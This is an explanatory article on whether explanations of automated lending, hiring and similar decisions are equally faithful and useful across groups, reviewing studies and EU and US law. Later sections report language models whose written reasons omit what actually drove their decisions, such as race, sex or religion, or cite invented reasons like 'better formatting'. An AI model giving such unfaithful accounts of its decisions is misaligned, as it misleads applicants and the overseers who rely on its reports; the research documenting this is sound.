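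*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) proves that trends and uncertainty about the future can invalidate even advice designed to be robust. Forecasts based on historical data made the advice more durable but only partly solved the problem. Advice can also become invalid when a model is trained for equal recourse. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated one such method, by Gupta and colleagues, over time. In one run, the initial advice was to raise one input, but fifteen steps later it was to lower both, so anyone still following the original advice would have been moving in the wrong direction.

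A lender can add a safety margin to its advice, but applicants then have to do more than the current model requires. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* examines how such margins affect fairness between groups, and whether a lender could reduce the conflict between the margins and fairness by choosing a different model. The lender could also take on the risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. If the income-only lender made a three-year promise, the average refused applicant in group A would have enough time to follow the advice, but the average one in group B would need four years.

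## Do different people understand and use the same explanation equally well?

Suppose Ana and a member of group A with the same finances and address receive identical letters saying they would have got their loans with £4,000 less debt. If only one understands the letter, the other can't act on it. Popoola and Sheppard address this case in the last of their five axioms, epistemic accessibility, which requires people in every group to be equally able to understand, contest and act on explanations. An auditor can check the other four axioms from data about models, explanations and costs, but checking this one requires research with readers. Much of that research measures how readers feel about an explanation, which is a poor predictor of what they can do with it.

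### Feeling informed and being informed

Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, showed 1,047 German students a decision tree that predicted who would drop out of university. The tree had either two levels of decisions or up to five, and a note below it gave its accuracy as 65% or 95%. Students rated the simpler tree slightly fairer, both for its explanation (a standardised effect of 0.16) and for its outcomes (0.12). The stated accuracy did not affect either rating, although students noticed it.

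Students who said they understood the tree were much more likely to rate the explanation as fair (0.69), partly because the questions overlap. One question about understanding asked whether the explanations helped students understand the criteria for the prediction, and one about fairness asked whether the reasons for the prediction were understandable. Lünich and Keller did not test whether students could read the tree correctly.

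*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that short texts by language models increased people's perceived understanding of charts that explain a model, and their trust in them. Here too, the study did not test actual comprehension, which it leaves to future work.

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. Each manager first saw the dashboard without an explanation and then with one of three explanations: a list of important features, counterfactuals, or the general ranking criteria. The managers rated each version and answered five factual questions about it with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

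All three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but test scores mostly did not improve. The table shows some of the scores, grouped by managers' self-assessed knowledge of AI.

| Explanation | Self-assessed knowledge of AI | Correct answers out of 5, without → with explanation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | No |
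| Important features | Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | No |
| Important features | High | 1.98 → 3.35 | Yes |
| Counterfactuals | Low | 2.93 → 2.36 | Yes |

Random guessing would give an average score of 1.67. Managers with little knowledge of AI scored 0.72 points higher than those with a lot when they didn't have the list of important features, but 0.87 points lower when they did. The same explanation may therefore help some readers but not others.

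However, the score of 1.98 is suspiciously close to what guessing would produce. Kalff and Simbeck assigned managers to explanations at random, so they expected this group to do about as well as the other managers with high self-assessed knowledge, but it did worse. Some of its later improvement may be a return to normal. The fall in scores with counterfactuals is also uncertain, because it comes from only about 30 managers and its p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after correcting for the nine combinations of explanation and knowledge level. The study is reasonable evidence that managers can like an explanation without learning from it, but weaker evidence about which managers are disadvantaged.

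### Readers who draw different conclusions

Two people can understand an explanation equally well and still disagree about what it shows. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 US workers on the website Mechanical Turk to each rate the fairness of six predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two kinds described the whole model, using either the weight of each input or reoffending rates in the data. The other two described the individual case, using either similar defendants or changes that would have reversed the prediction. In two of the six cases, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

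Explanations of the individual case were better at drawing attention to these two predictions. The most effective kind stated that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. But this lowered fairness ratings only among workers who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the workers considered using race fair or had no view. They did not rate the original model as less fair than a second model that Dodge and colleagues had trained on data corrected for racial bias.

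This result is tentative because it depends on how Dodge and colleagues analysed the data. The combined effect of explanation, model and type of case was far from significant (p = 0.66) until they accounted for workers' views on race (p = 0.03), and they had tried several other combinations of personal characteristics first. If the result is right, it also limits what epistemic accessibility can require, because a court can make sure that every reader learns that race was decisive without being able to make them all object.

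### Fairer decisions without better judgement

To study what people do with an explanation, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, which were right in eight of the 14 cases. The six errors all followed gender stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors. One group of participants saw no explanation, a second saw highlights on words relevant to the task, such as "faculty", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband". The two sets of highlights came from different models that gave the same recommendations for all 14 biographies.

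| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in the share of professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Gendered highlights halved the gap in errors, but participants did not get better at spotting wrong recommendations. They mistook fewer women professors and more men professors for teachers. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation with gendered highlights than with task-relevant ones, but these overrides were no more accurate.

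The choice of biographies helps explain this. Of the six women the system called teachers, three were teachers and three were professors. A participant who overrode these recommendations at random would have made one new error for each error corrected, while calling more women professors.

Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. They overrode more correct recommendations as well as more incorrect ones. Their low rating of the model with gendered highlights was reasonable as a judgement of its reasons, since it relied on gendered words. But the model rated as fairer made the same stereotyped errors, and participants who saw its highlights corrected fewer of the errors about men. An organisation that chose the explanations people found fairest would have chosen the ones that widened the gap between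 women and men.

### Whose reasons do explanations match?

An explanation can also be more plausible to some groups of readers than to others. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited 744 people in six equal groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and marked the words that justified their answers. The researchers then compared these words with those that two attribution methods ranked as most important to the predictions of 16 language models. They used only texts on which all six groups had given the same answer, so that differences in answers would not affect the comparison of reasons.

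The main score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the words an explanation highlights match the words a reader marks as reasons. If the explanation highlights four words, the reader marks four, and two are the same, the score is 0.5. For the reviews, the explanations generally matched the reasons of older and white participants best. The match differed little between groups for the common-sense questions.

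With one of the attribution methods, the average score was only 0.29, so the explanations matched no group's reasons well. The average gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054, about a fifth of that score. Larger models usually gave better answers but matched people's reasons less closely, and their gaps were no smaller. A model could agree with a group's answers without matching the group's reasons, so an audit of answers alone would have missed the difference.

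The groups in this study are the people who supplied the reasons. In the hate-speech study by Talukdar and colleagues, the groups are the eight identities that the posts targeted, including women, refugees and Jewish people. For each identity, that study averages how closely the explanations match the words that people marked. Its "explanation fairness gap" is the highest average minus the lowest. A gap of zero would mean that explanations of posts about refugees were as plausible, by this measure, as explanations of posts about women. The gap does not measure whether refugees and other readers find the explanations equally plausible.

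Talukdar and colleagues report that the gap between groups fell from 0.08 for BERT to 0.03 for their method, Fair-REF, with Integrated Gradients, and from 0.07 to 0.02 with SHAP. These figures probably overstate the method's effect, because Fair-REF builds on a different language model, RoBERTa. Compared with ordinary RoBERTa, Fair-REF reduced the Integrated Gradients gap from 0.058 to 0.030. Training on the marked words alone reduced it only to 0.052, so most of the reduction came from the adversary that stops the model from identifying the targeted group. Under SHAP, the differences between groups were not statistically significant even for BERT. The BERT figures are also inconsistent, because the best and worst averages under Integrated Gradients, 0.58 and 0.47, differ by 0.11, not the reported 0.08.

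Both studies measure plausibility, but a lender can make explanations equally plausible to two groups by making them less faithful to the model. Suppose members of group A expect lenders to judge them by income and debt, while members of group B expect their address to count against them. If the lender sent each group the letter it expected, both would find their letters plausible. But group A's indebted Northside residents would never learn about the address penalty, and members of group B who live elsewhere would blame an address that had not counted against them. When accurate explanations surprise one group more than another, the lender can honestly remove the difference only by changing the model or explaining it better.

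### Who takes part in the studies?

The people most likely to struggle with an explanation are often missing from these studies. Dodge and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed more than 1,000 online tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. Schoeffer and colleagues required fluent English. Lünich and Keller's participants were all university students, and they needed a computer because the decision tree did not display properly on a phone. Only 1% of participants in Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' study said they did not speak English well. A lender's applicants will include people who meet none of these conditions.

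The participants also did not receive explanations of decisions about themselves. Those in the biography study earned an extra £0.05 for each correct answer. Someone who has just lost the chance of a home may read the explanation more carefully, or be too upset to understand it.

Most samples are also too small to compare groups. Dodge and colleagues found that workers' own race and gender had no significant effect on their fairness ratings, but only about 34 of the 160 workers did not identify as white, or about four in each of the experiment's eight versions. About 42 of Schoeffer and colleagues' 600 participants were Black, or 14 per version. If 80% of one group and 70% of another understood a letter, researchers would need about 290 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

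*Explanation Navigator* (2026) comes closer to making such a comparison possible. It tested how accurately 316 people understood two types of explanation, and recorded their age, gender and familiarity with credit applications. Almost equal numbers of women and men took part, but only 25 people were 60 or older, and only 26 knew nothing about applying for credit.

### Can equal accessibility be measured?

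Popoola and Sheppard write that no quantitative metric in the literature captures epistemic accessibility. For comprehension, this claim is too strong. Once researchers have a test with right and wrong answers, they can calculate

comprehension gap = average score in group A − average score in group B

Kalff and Simbeck published the scores needed for such a calculation eight months before the survey appeared, although their groups differed in self-assessed knowledge of AI, not in a protected attribute. Talukdar and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Nguyen and colleagues on how explanations of anti-Asian hate speech affect content moderators unequally. Researchers had therefore started to compare readers but had not agreed on a standard measure.

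The claim is more convincing for the axiom as a whole, which also covers the ability to contest decisions and act on explanations. A comprehension test can understate inequality in these abilities. Suppose 90% of refused applicants in group A and 75% in group B understand that their address lowered their score. Of those who understand, 60% in group A and 40% in group B know how to appeal. Then 54% of refused applicants in group A and 30% in group B both understand this and know how to appeal, so the gap grows from 15 to 24 percentage points.

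| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the reason | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Understand it and know how to appeal | 54% | 30% | 24 points |

An auditor who measured only comprehension would miss more than a third of the gap. Part of the remedy is also outside the letter, such as free advice for people who want to appeal.

### The same letter for everyone, or one that suits the reader?

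People who find the standard letter harder to understand could get one written for them. Lünich and Keller recommend matching the complexity of explanations to readers' abilities and prior knowledge, because otherwise people who already understand AI will benefit most. Dodge and colleagues also discuss personalised explanations.

Personalised letters can conflict with Popoola and Sheppard's own definition of fair explanations, conditional invariance, which allows no difference between groups among people with the same relevant inputs. Suppose 10% of group A and 40% of group B struggle with the standard letter, and the lender sends them a plain-language version instead. Among applicants with the same income, debt and address, members of group B would then get the plain letter four times as often. If the wording counts as part of the explanation, the lender's attempt to satisfy the fifth axiom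 violates conditional invariance. Sending everyone the standard letter would avoid this but violate the axiom.

The lender can avoid most of this conflict by keeping the content the same and varying only the presentation. Every version of Ana's letter would have to include the 12-point penalty and the changes that would have got her the loan, but the language, length and layout could differ. But shortening a letter usually means leaving something out, and that could be the penalty. The students in Lünich and Keller's study considered simpler decision trees fairer, so a lender that judged its letters by customer satisfaction might even get better ratings by leaving the penalty out.

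Someone also has to decide who gets which version. Choosing by group membership would rely on stereotypes and give plain letters to many people who don't need them. Choosing by readers' own assessment of their knowledge is unreliable. Among managers using the dashboard without explanations, those who rated their knowledge highly had the lowest of Kalff and Simbeck's scores in the table above. Choosing by readers' opinions would be worse. Dodge and colleagues found that people who already trusted machine learning became even more confident in a prediction's fairness after seeing an explanation of the whole model. A lender could exploit this by sending such explanations to trusting customers without disclosing the input that decided their case.

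A safer arrangement is to send everybody a plain letter with all the decisive facts and let them choose whether they also want the full calculation, a translation or a conversation with an employee. The lender would still need to check whether both groups use these options equally, because an applicant who does not realise that a letter is incomplete has no reason to ask for more.

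## Do language models justify the same decision equally well for everyone?

A lender that wanted to offer every applicant a plain letter, a translation and answers to questions would probably use a language model to write them. LIME and SHAP probe the model that made the decision, but a language model can write a convincing justification without access to the decision model. The checks an auditor can make depend on what the language model is used for.

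| Job | Ana's letter | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Put an attribution into words | The language model receives her SHAP values and describes them. | The SHAP values |
| Justify someone else's decision | It receives her details and the fact that the lender refused her. | Letters to similar applicants |
| Decide and explain | It reads her application, refuses her and gives reasons. | Its decisions when her details change |

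A language model told only that the lender refused Ana could name the Northside penalty only by luck. It could also write an equally persuasive letter approving her.

### An audit of justifications

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tested how language models justify decisions already set by the prompt. The study used 80 scenarios, 20 each from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or other sign of the person's group. Race varied in 29 scenarios, gender in 21, age in 15 and religion in eight, while seven combined several attributes. Five models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 32B, justified the decision in both versions, which produced 400 pairs of justifications.

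Veldanda's taxonomy of explanation fairness has five dimensions, measured in eight ways. The table gives the average difference in score between the two texts in a pair, regardless of which group's text scored higher.

| Dimension | Measure | Average difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | 29.9 | 0.46 |
| | Distinct reasons, estimated by grouping similar sentences | 3.7 | 0.77 |
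| Tone | Sentiment, from −1 to +1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Hedging | Weighted share of words such as "unclear" and "might" | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| Complexity | US school grade needed to read the text | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| | Different words as a share of all words | 0.045 | 0.59 |
| | Specialist terms as a share of all words | 0.011 | 0.77 |
| Decision-linked variation | Change in the text when the decision is reversed | 0.13 | 0.57 |

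For hedging, each word or phrase that expresses uncertainty has a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is the total weight divided by the number of words. "It is unclear whether your income might cover the loan" has ten words, with a weight of 3 for "unclear" and 2 for "might", so it scores 0.5.

To measure decision-linked variation, Veldanda asked the model to justify the opposite decision about the same person and calculated

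variation = 1 − cos(embed(e), embed(e′))

where e and e′ are the two justifications and "embed" converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. A vague letter that would suit either decision therefore scores near zero. Veldanda treats this measure as exploratory, since a high score does not establish that the text gives the real reasons.

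All eight measures showed statistically significant differences, with p-values of about 10⁻⁶² or less. Veldanda concluded that the disparities were systematic.

### Differences that cannot be negative

Those p-values are much weaker evidence than they look. For each pair, Veldanda calculated

Δ = | m(e_A) − m(e_B) |

where m is the measure and e_A and e_B are the texts for the two groups, and then tested whether Δ was typically greater than zero. This test has the same flaw as the one Balagopalan and colleagues used for fidelity gaps, because an absolute difference is never negative and any variation counts as evidence of disparity. Swapping the group labels in half the pairs would leave the result unchanged.

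If all 400 pairs differ, however slightly, this test gives a p-value of about 1.37 × 10⁻⁶⁷. The correction for testing eight measures doubles that figure when four of them tie for the lowest value. The study's four lowest p-values are all 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, the smallest the test could give. They show that the two texts in a pair almost never had identical scores.

The effect sizes have the same problem. Suppose a language model writes letters whose lengths follow a bell curve, with an average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 20, and the applicant's group does not affect length. Two letters will then differ by about 23 words on average. Veldanda's effect size divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives 1.32 here. That is well above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect, and above every figure in the table. It would still be 1.32 if the letters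 varied ten times as much.

What the study lacks is a comparison within groups. Changing one white man's name to another's can also change a text, even with the model's randomness turned down to zero, as it was here. An auditor could measure that ordinary variation and subtract it:

excess disparity = average difference between groups − average difference within groups

If texts for a man and a woman differ by 30 words on average, and texts for two men or two women differ by 28, only the extra two words might reflect gender. Without the second figure, we can't tell how much of Veldanda's 29.9-word difference is related to group membership.

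One model, Qwen3 32B, also accounts for about half of that average. Its texts differed by 74 words per pair, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. This difference would be a serious fault in a lender's letters if it followed group membership, but it may have a technical cause. The study limited responses to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and removed any private reasoning before scoring, so long reasoning could have left little room for the explanation.

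### Longer for women, fewer reasons for Muslims

Veldanda also reports signed differences, which show whether one group consistently received more than the other. The asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities minus white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
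| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |
| Combined attributes | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

None of the five signed measures that Veldanda published differed significantly by race, and none of the comparisons showed a significant difference in tone. Women received longer texts than men in 60% of pairs, though longer texts are not necessarily better.

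The result for Muslims would be the most worrying if it held up, because someone who receives fewer reasons has less to contest. But the 40 pairs come from only eight scenarios, each given to five models. If each scenario counted once, all eight would have to show a difference in the same direction for this kind of test to reach significance. The p-value of 0.032 is also one of 25 in the signed analysis, and about one of those should fall below 0.05 by chance alone. The result justifies a larger study of religion, but it is too weak to conclude yet that language models give Muslims poorer explanations.

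Signed averages can miss some unfairness too. If a model wrote more for women who applied to be nurses and less for women who applied to be engineers, the differences could cancel out in the average. A comparison with ordinary variation within groups would detect this.

Veldanda then instructed the two models with the largest differences either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Only six of 32 comparisons showed a significant improvement. Four were reductions of 78% to 95% in the gap in decision-linked variation, though texts that had become equally vague for everyone would produce the same result. The other two were modest reductions in the gap in the number of reasons, for one model. Length, tone, hedging and complexity did not improve significantly.

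Veldanda suggests that these differences in style may come from the models' original training, which instructions cannot undo. A simpler explanation, which the missing baseline leaves open, is that most of the difference in length was ordinary variation between two texts, so there was little unfairness for an instruction to remove.

### An audit with a placebo

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) included the kind of control that Veldanda's study lacks, although they examined decisions, not justifications. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Some sets of candidates had names from different racial groups. In placebo sets, all the names came from the same group, so any apparent difference between the arbitrarily labelled candidates was a false alarm. They also tested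 the method on planted disparities of known size. It measured a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In hiring, candidates with Black names had ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect on rank.

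In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points relative to white ones, but the two groups had different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points. An audit of letters could go wrong in the same way, since a group with more complicated finances will tend to receive longer explanations.

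### Putting known reasons into words

When a language model describes SHAP values, an auditor can check each statement against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked descriptions this way for 100 people with unfavourable decisions in each of four datasets. They gave five language models each person's details and three largest SHAP values, and varied whether the prompt included protected attributes such as sex and race, left them out, or replaced one with a false value. If changing the attribute alone changes the text, the attribute is the cause, but if a difference between groups persists when the attribute is left out, something else in people's details must be causing it.

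| What differed | Language model | Result | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the text correctly stated if the most important input helped or hurt | GPT-4o mini | Correct for 37% of women and 70% of men in employment data | Work experience |
| Share of less important inputs mentioned | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% for non-white law school applicants when the prompt gave their race, 28.0% when it did not | Disclosure of race |
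| Tone, from −1 to +1 | GPT-4.1 | 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls in school data | The label "boy" |

The error about work experience shows that a mistake can affect mainly women even if it does not depend on sex. Having one to five years' experience had counted in employees' favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. About half of the women had this much experience, compared with a quarter of the men. The same error affected younger employees, and relabelling them as older barely changed how often it occurred. Hiding age or sex from the language model could not have corrected the error.

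Explanations for non-white applicants were shorter because Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often added a sentence assuring them that race and gender had played no role. It did so for 38% of non-white applicants but only 12% of white ones. The assurance was true, because the model that made the predictions had not received either attribute, but it left less room for other information in letters limited to 250 words. Relabelling non-white applicants as white reduced the frequency of the assurance from 38% to 10%.

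The better language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, produced none of the 19 significant differences in accuracy, but they still produced differences in content and tone. Withholding protected attributes removed most of these, although GPT-4o mini added more false details about women when the prompt omitted their sex. The lender should therefore leave group membership out of the prompt, use a capable model, and check every letter against the SHAP values before sending it. Van den Bulck and colleagues automated such a check with another language model, which extracted the facts without error from 94 of 100 texts.

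### Reasons for a model's own decision

When a language model makes the decision itself, there are no SHAP values to check its explanation against, and the explanation may leave out what the decision was actually based on. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with one of the first demonstrations of this. Turpin's team added weak evidence to ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, and found that language models used the evidence to rationalise answers influenced by social bias.

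Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and left everything else the same, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, personality and age, but never gender.

To turn such comparisons into a measure, they calculate two numbers for each piece of information in a question. The causal effect (CE) is how much the model's answers change when that information changes. The implied effect (EE) is how often the explanations cite it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

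F(x) = correlation(CE, EE)

The table applies this to GPT-4o and a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The model had to say which man was "generally incompetent", or that it could not tell.

| Information | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

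Faithfulness was −0.34 because the explanations cited factors that hardly affected the answers and omitted those that affected them most. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it could not tell, and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. But when the question did not mention wealth, it often named the man who had asked for help. The hidden influence was not simply prejudice, because the model seems to have been avoiding a judgement about a poor man, probably as a result of its safety training, without acknowledging this.

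Across 30 such questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide and overlapping margins of error. This ranking is less useful than the pattern of omissions behind it, since GPT-3.5 scored highest but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. The score is also a correlation, so it can be perfect even when most explanations omit the main reason. For example, if three pieces of information have effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and explanations cite them 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, the score is 1.

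### Silence about race and sex in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for such omissions in hiring. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, language models treated résumés that differed only in the name almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is consistent with this, because they used minimal prompts.

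Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or gender. The most direct test covered 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. The model never acknowledged this influence in its written reasoning.

This kind of omission makes explanations less accurate for one group than for the other. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 Black candidates and 40 of 100 white candidates with the same résumés for interviews, and race never counts against a Black candidate. Ten white candidates would then miss an interview because of their race. If no rejection letter mentions race, 10 of the 60 letters to white candidates omit the decisive reason, while none of the 50 letters to Black candidates do.

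In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for hidden influences and applied it to seven models that decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. Their system changes one detail, such as a name, and records the cases in which the decision flips. It flags the detail if decisions flip significantly more often in one direction and no more than 30% of the explanations in those cases cite it. All the gender effects it flagged favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. In hiring, most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

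In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the same ratio. The refused applicant would have no reason to suspect that anything but debt was involved. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, only 12.4% of the explanations cited religion.

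Some models mention race more often than others. For one race-related detail, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses and GPT-4.1 in 6%. In loan decisions, however, Grok typically dismissed race as irrelevant rather than admitting its influence, and the definition that Arcuschin and colleagues use counts such a dismissal as a mention. Their study would therefore miss a model that falsely denied considering race, so it probably understates how often explanations mislead.

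Language models also give unfounded reasons for choosing between equally qualified candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), some models described two candidates as equally qualified and then justified choosing one by citing "better formatting", although the résumés were formatted similarly.

### Changing the decision instead of the wording

Telling a model to be fair does not reliably remove the hidden influence. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese job applications and found that a preference for women persisted even when the models were explicitly told to disregard names and gender. Deleting the names removed almost all of this preference, but other details can also suggest a candidate's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges even when the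 résumés were otherwise anonymous.

Their own remedy alters the model's internal calculations. They identify a direction u in those calculations that distinguishes, for example, Black from white candidates, and the midpoint b between the two groups along it. For every internal state v, they then compute

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the candidate's position along that direction. This moves everybody to the midpoint. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting tested, including the one with college affiliations, and the models lost little general ability. An explanation that omits race is then much closer to the truth, because race has almost stopped affecting the decision. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a commercial model does not have.

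Such a lender can still resubmit applications with one detail altered and see whether the decision changes. This test does not depend on what the model writes, which matters more now that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute.

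## Does the law require fair explanations?

If a lender's language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's religion, but the letter cites only debt, the lender has given a false reason. EU and US law often forbid giving false reasons, whether an employee, a template or a language model wrote the letter. It is less clear whether they forbid explanations that are more often false, or just less useful, for one group than for another. None of the main rules on explanations expressly requires them to be equally good for all groups.

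| Rule | Must anyone explain? | Must the explanation be accurate and intelligible? | Must it be equally good for every group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, on request, if a fully automated decision significantly affects someone | Yes to both | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, but to the organisation that uses the system | The organisation must be able to interpret the output | Not stated, though instructions cover the system's performance for specific groups |
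| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request, for many decisions based on high-risk systems | "Clear and meaningful", with no mention of accuracy | Not stated |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Yes, after a refusal of credit | The reasons must be accurate, but the lender need not say how they counted | Not stated, though the Act bans discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction" |

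### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions can usually contest the result, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble.

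In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that the law does require fair explanations. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found her not creditworthy. The explanation she received implied the opposite decision, which is the same fault the £15,000 rule has for Ana.

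The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company must provide it even if its system is complicated. If the real assessment differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the real one.

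The judgment thus requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible. It also suggests that a company might satisfy the duty with a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result. But people must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. If a letter told Ana only that she would have got the loan with £4,000 less debt, it would probably fall short, because she would not learn that the lender had used her postcode.

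The Court did not consider whether explanations must be equally good for different groups. If every company complied fully, explanations would be equally accurate, because everyone would learn what had actually happened to their data. But companies with opaque models often explain them with approximations that are wrong for some people, and each of those people has to discover and contest the error alone, which can take years. In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed CK's right to information, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in 2025.

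An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK needed other people's results to check the explanation she was given, and proposed a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after her own. The CJEU did not make such a list compulsory. When a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

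This matters for equality between groups, because nobody can detect a fidelity gap from a single explanation. Data protection regulators can demand all the information they need for their tasks, so they could compare explanations across groups even though CK could not. They would also need to know each person's group, which many companies do not record.

### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a lender buys a scoring model, Article 13 requires the developer to give the lender instructions that help it understand the model, and Article 86 requires the lender to give an explanation to people like Ana.

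*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) quotes both provisions. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy and its performance for specific groups of people. This comes closer than any other rule in the table to requiring figures for each group, but the figures describe the system, not its explanations. A developer could report that a model predicts repayment equally well for groups A and B and leave out a 15-point gap in the fidelity of its explanations.

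Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies even if an employee makes the final decision based on the system's output, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. It is narrower in other respects. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

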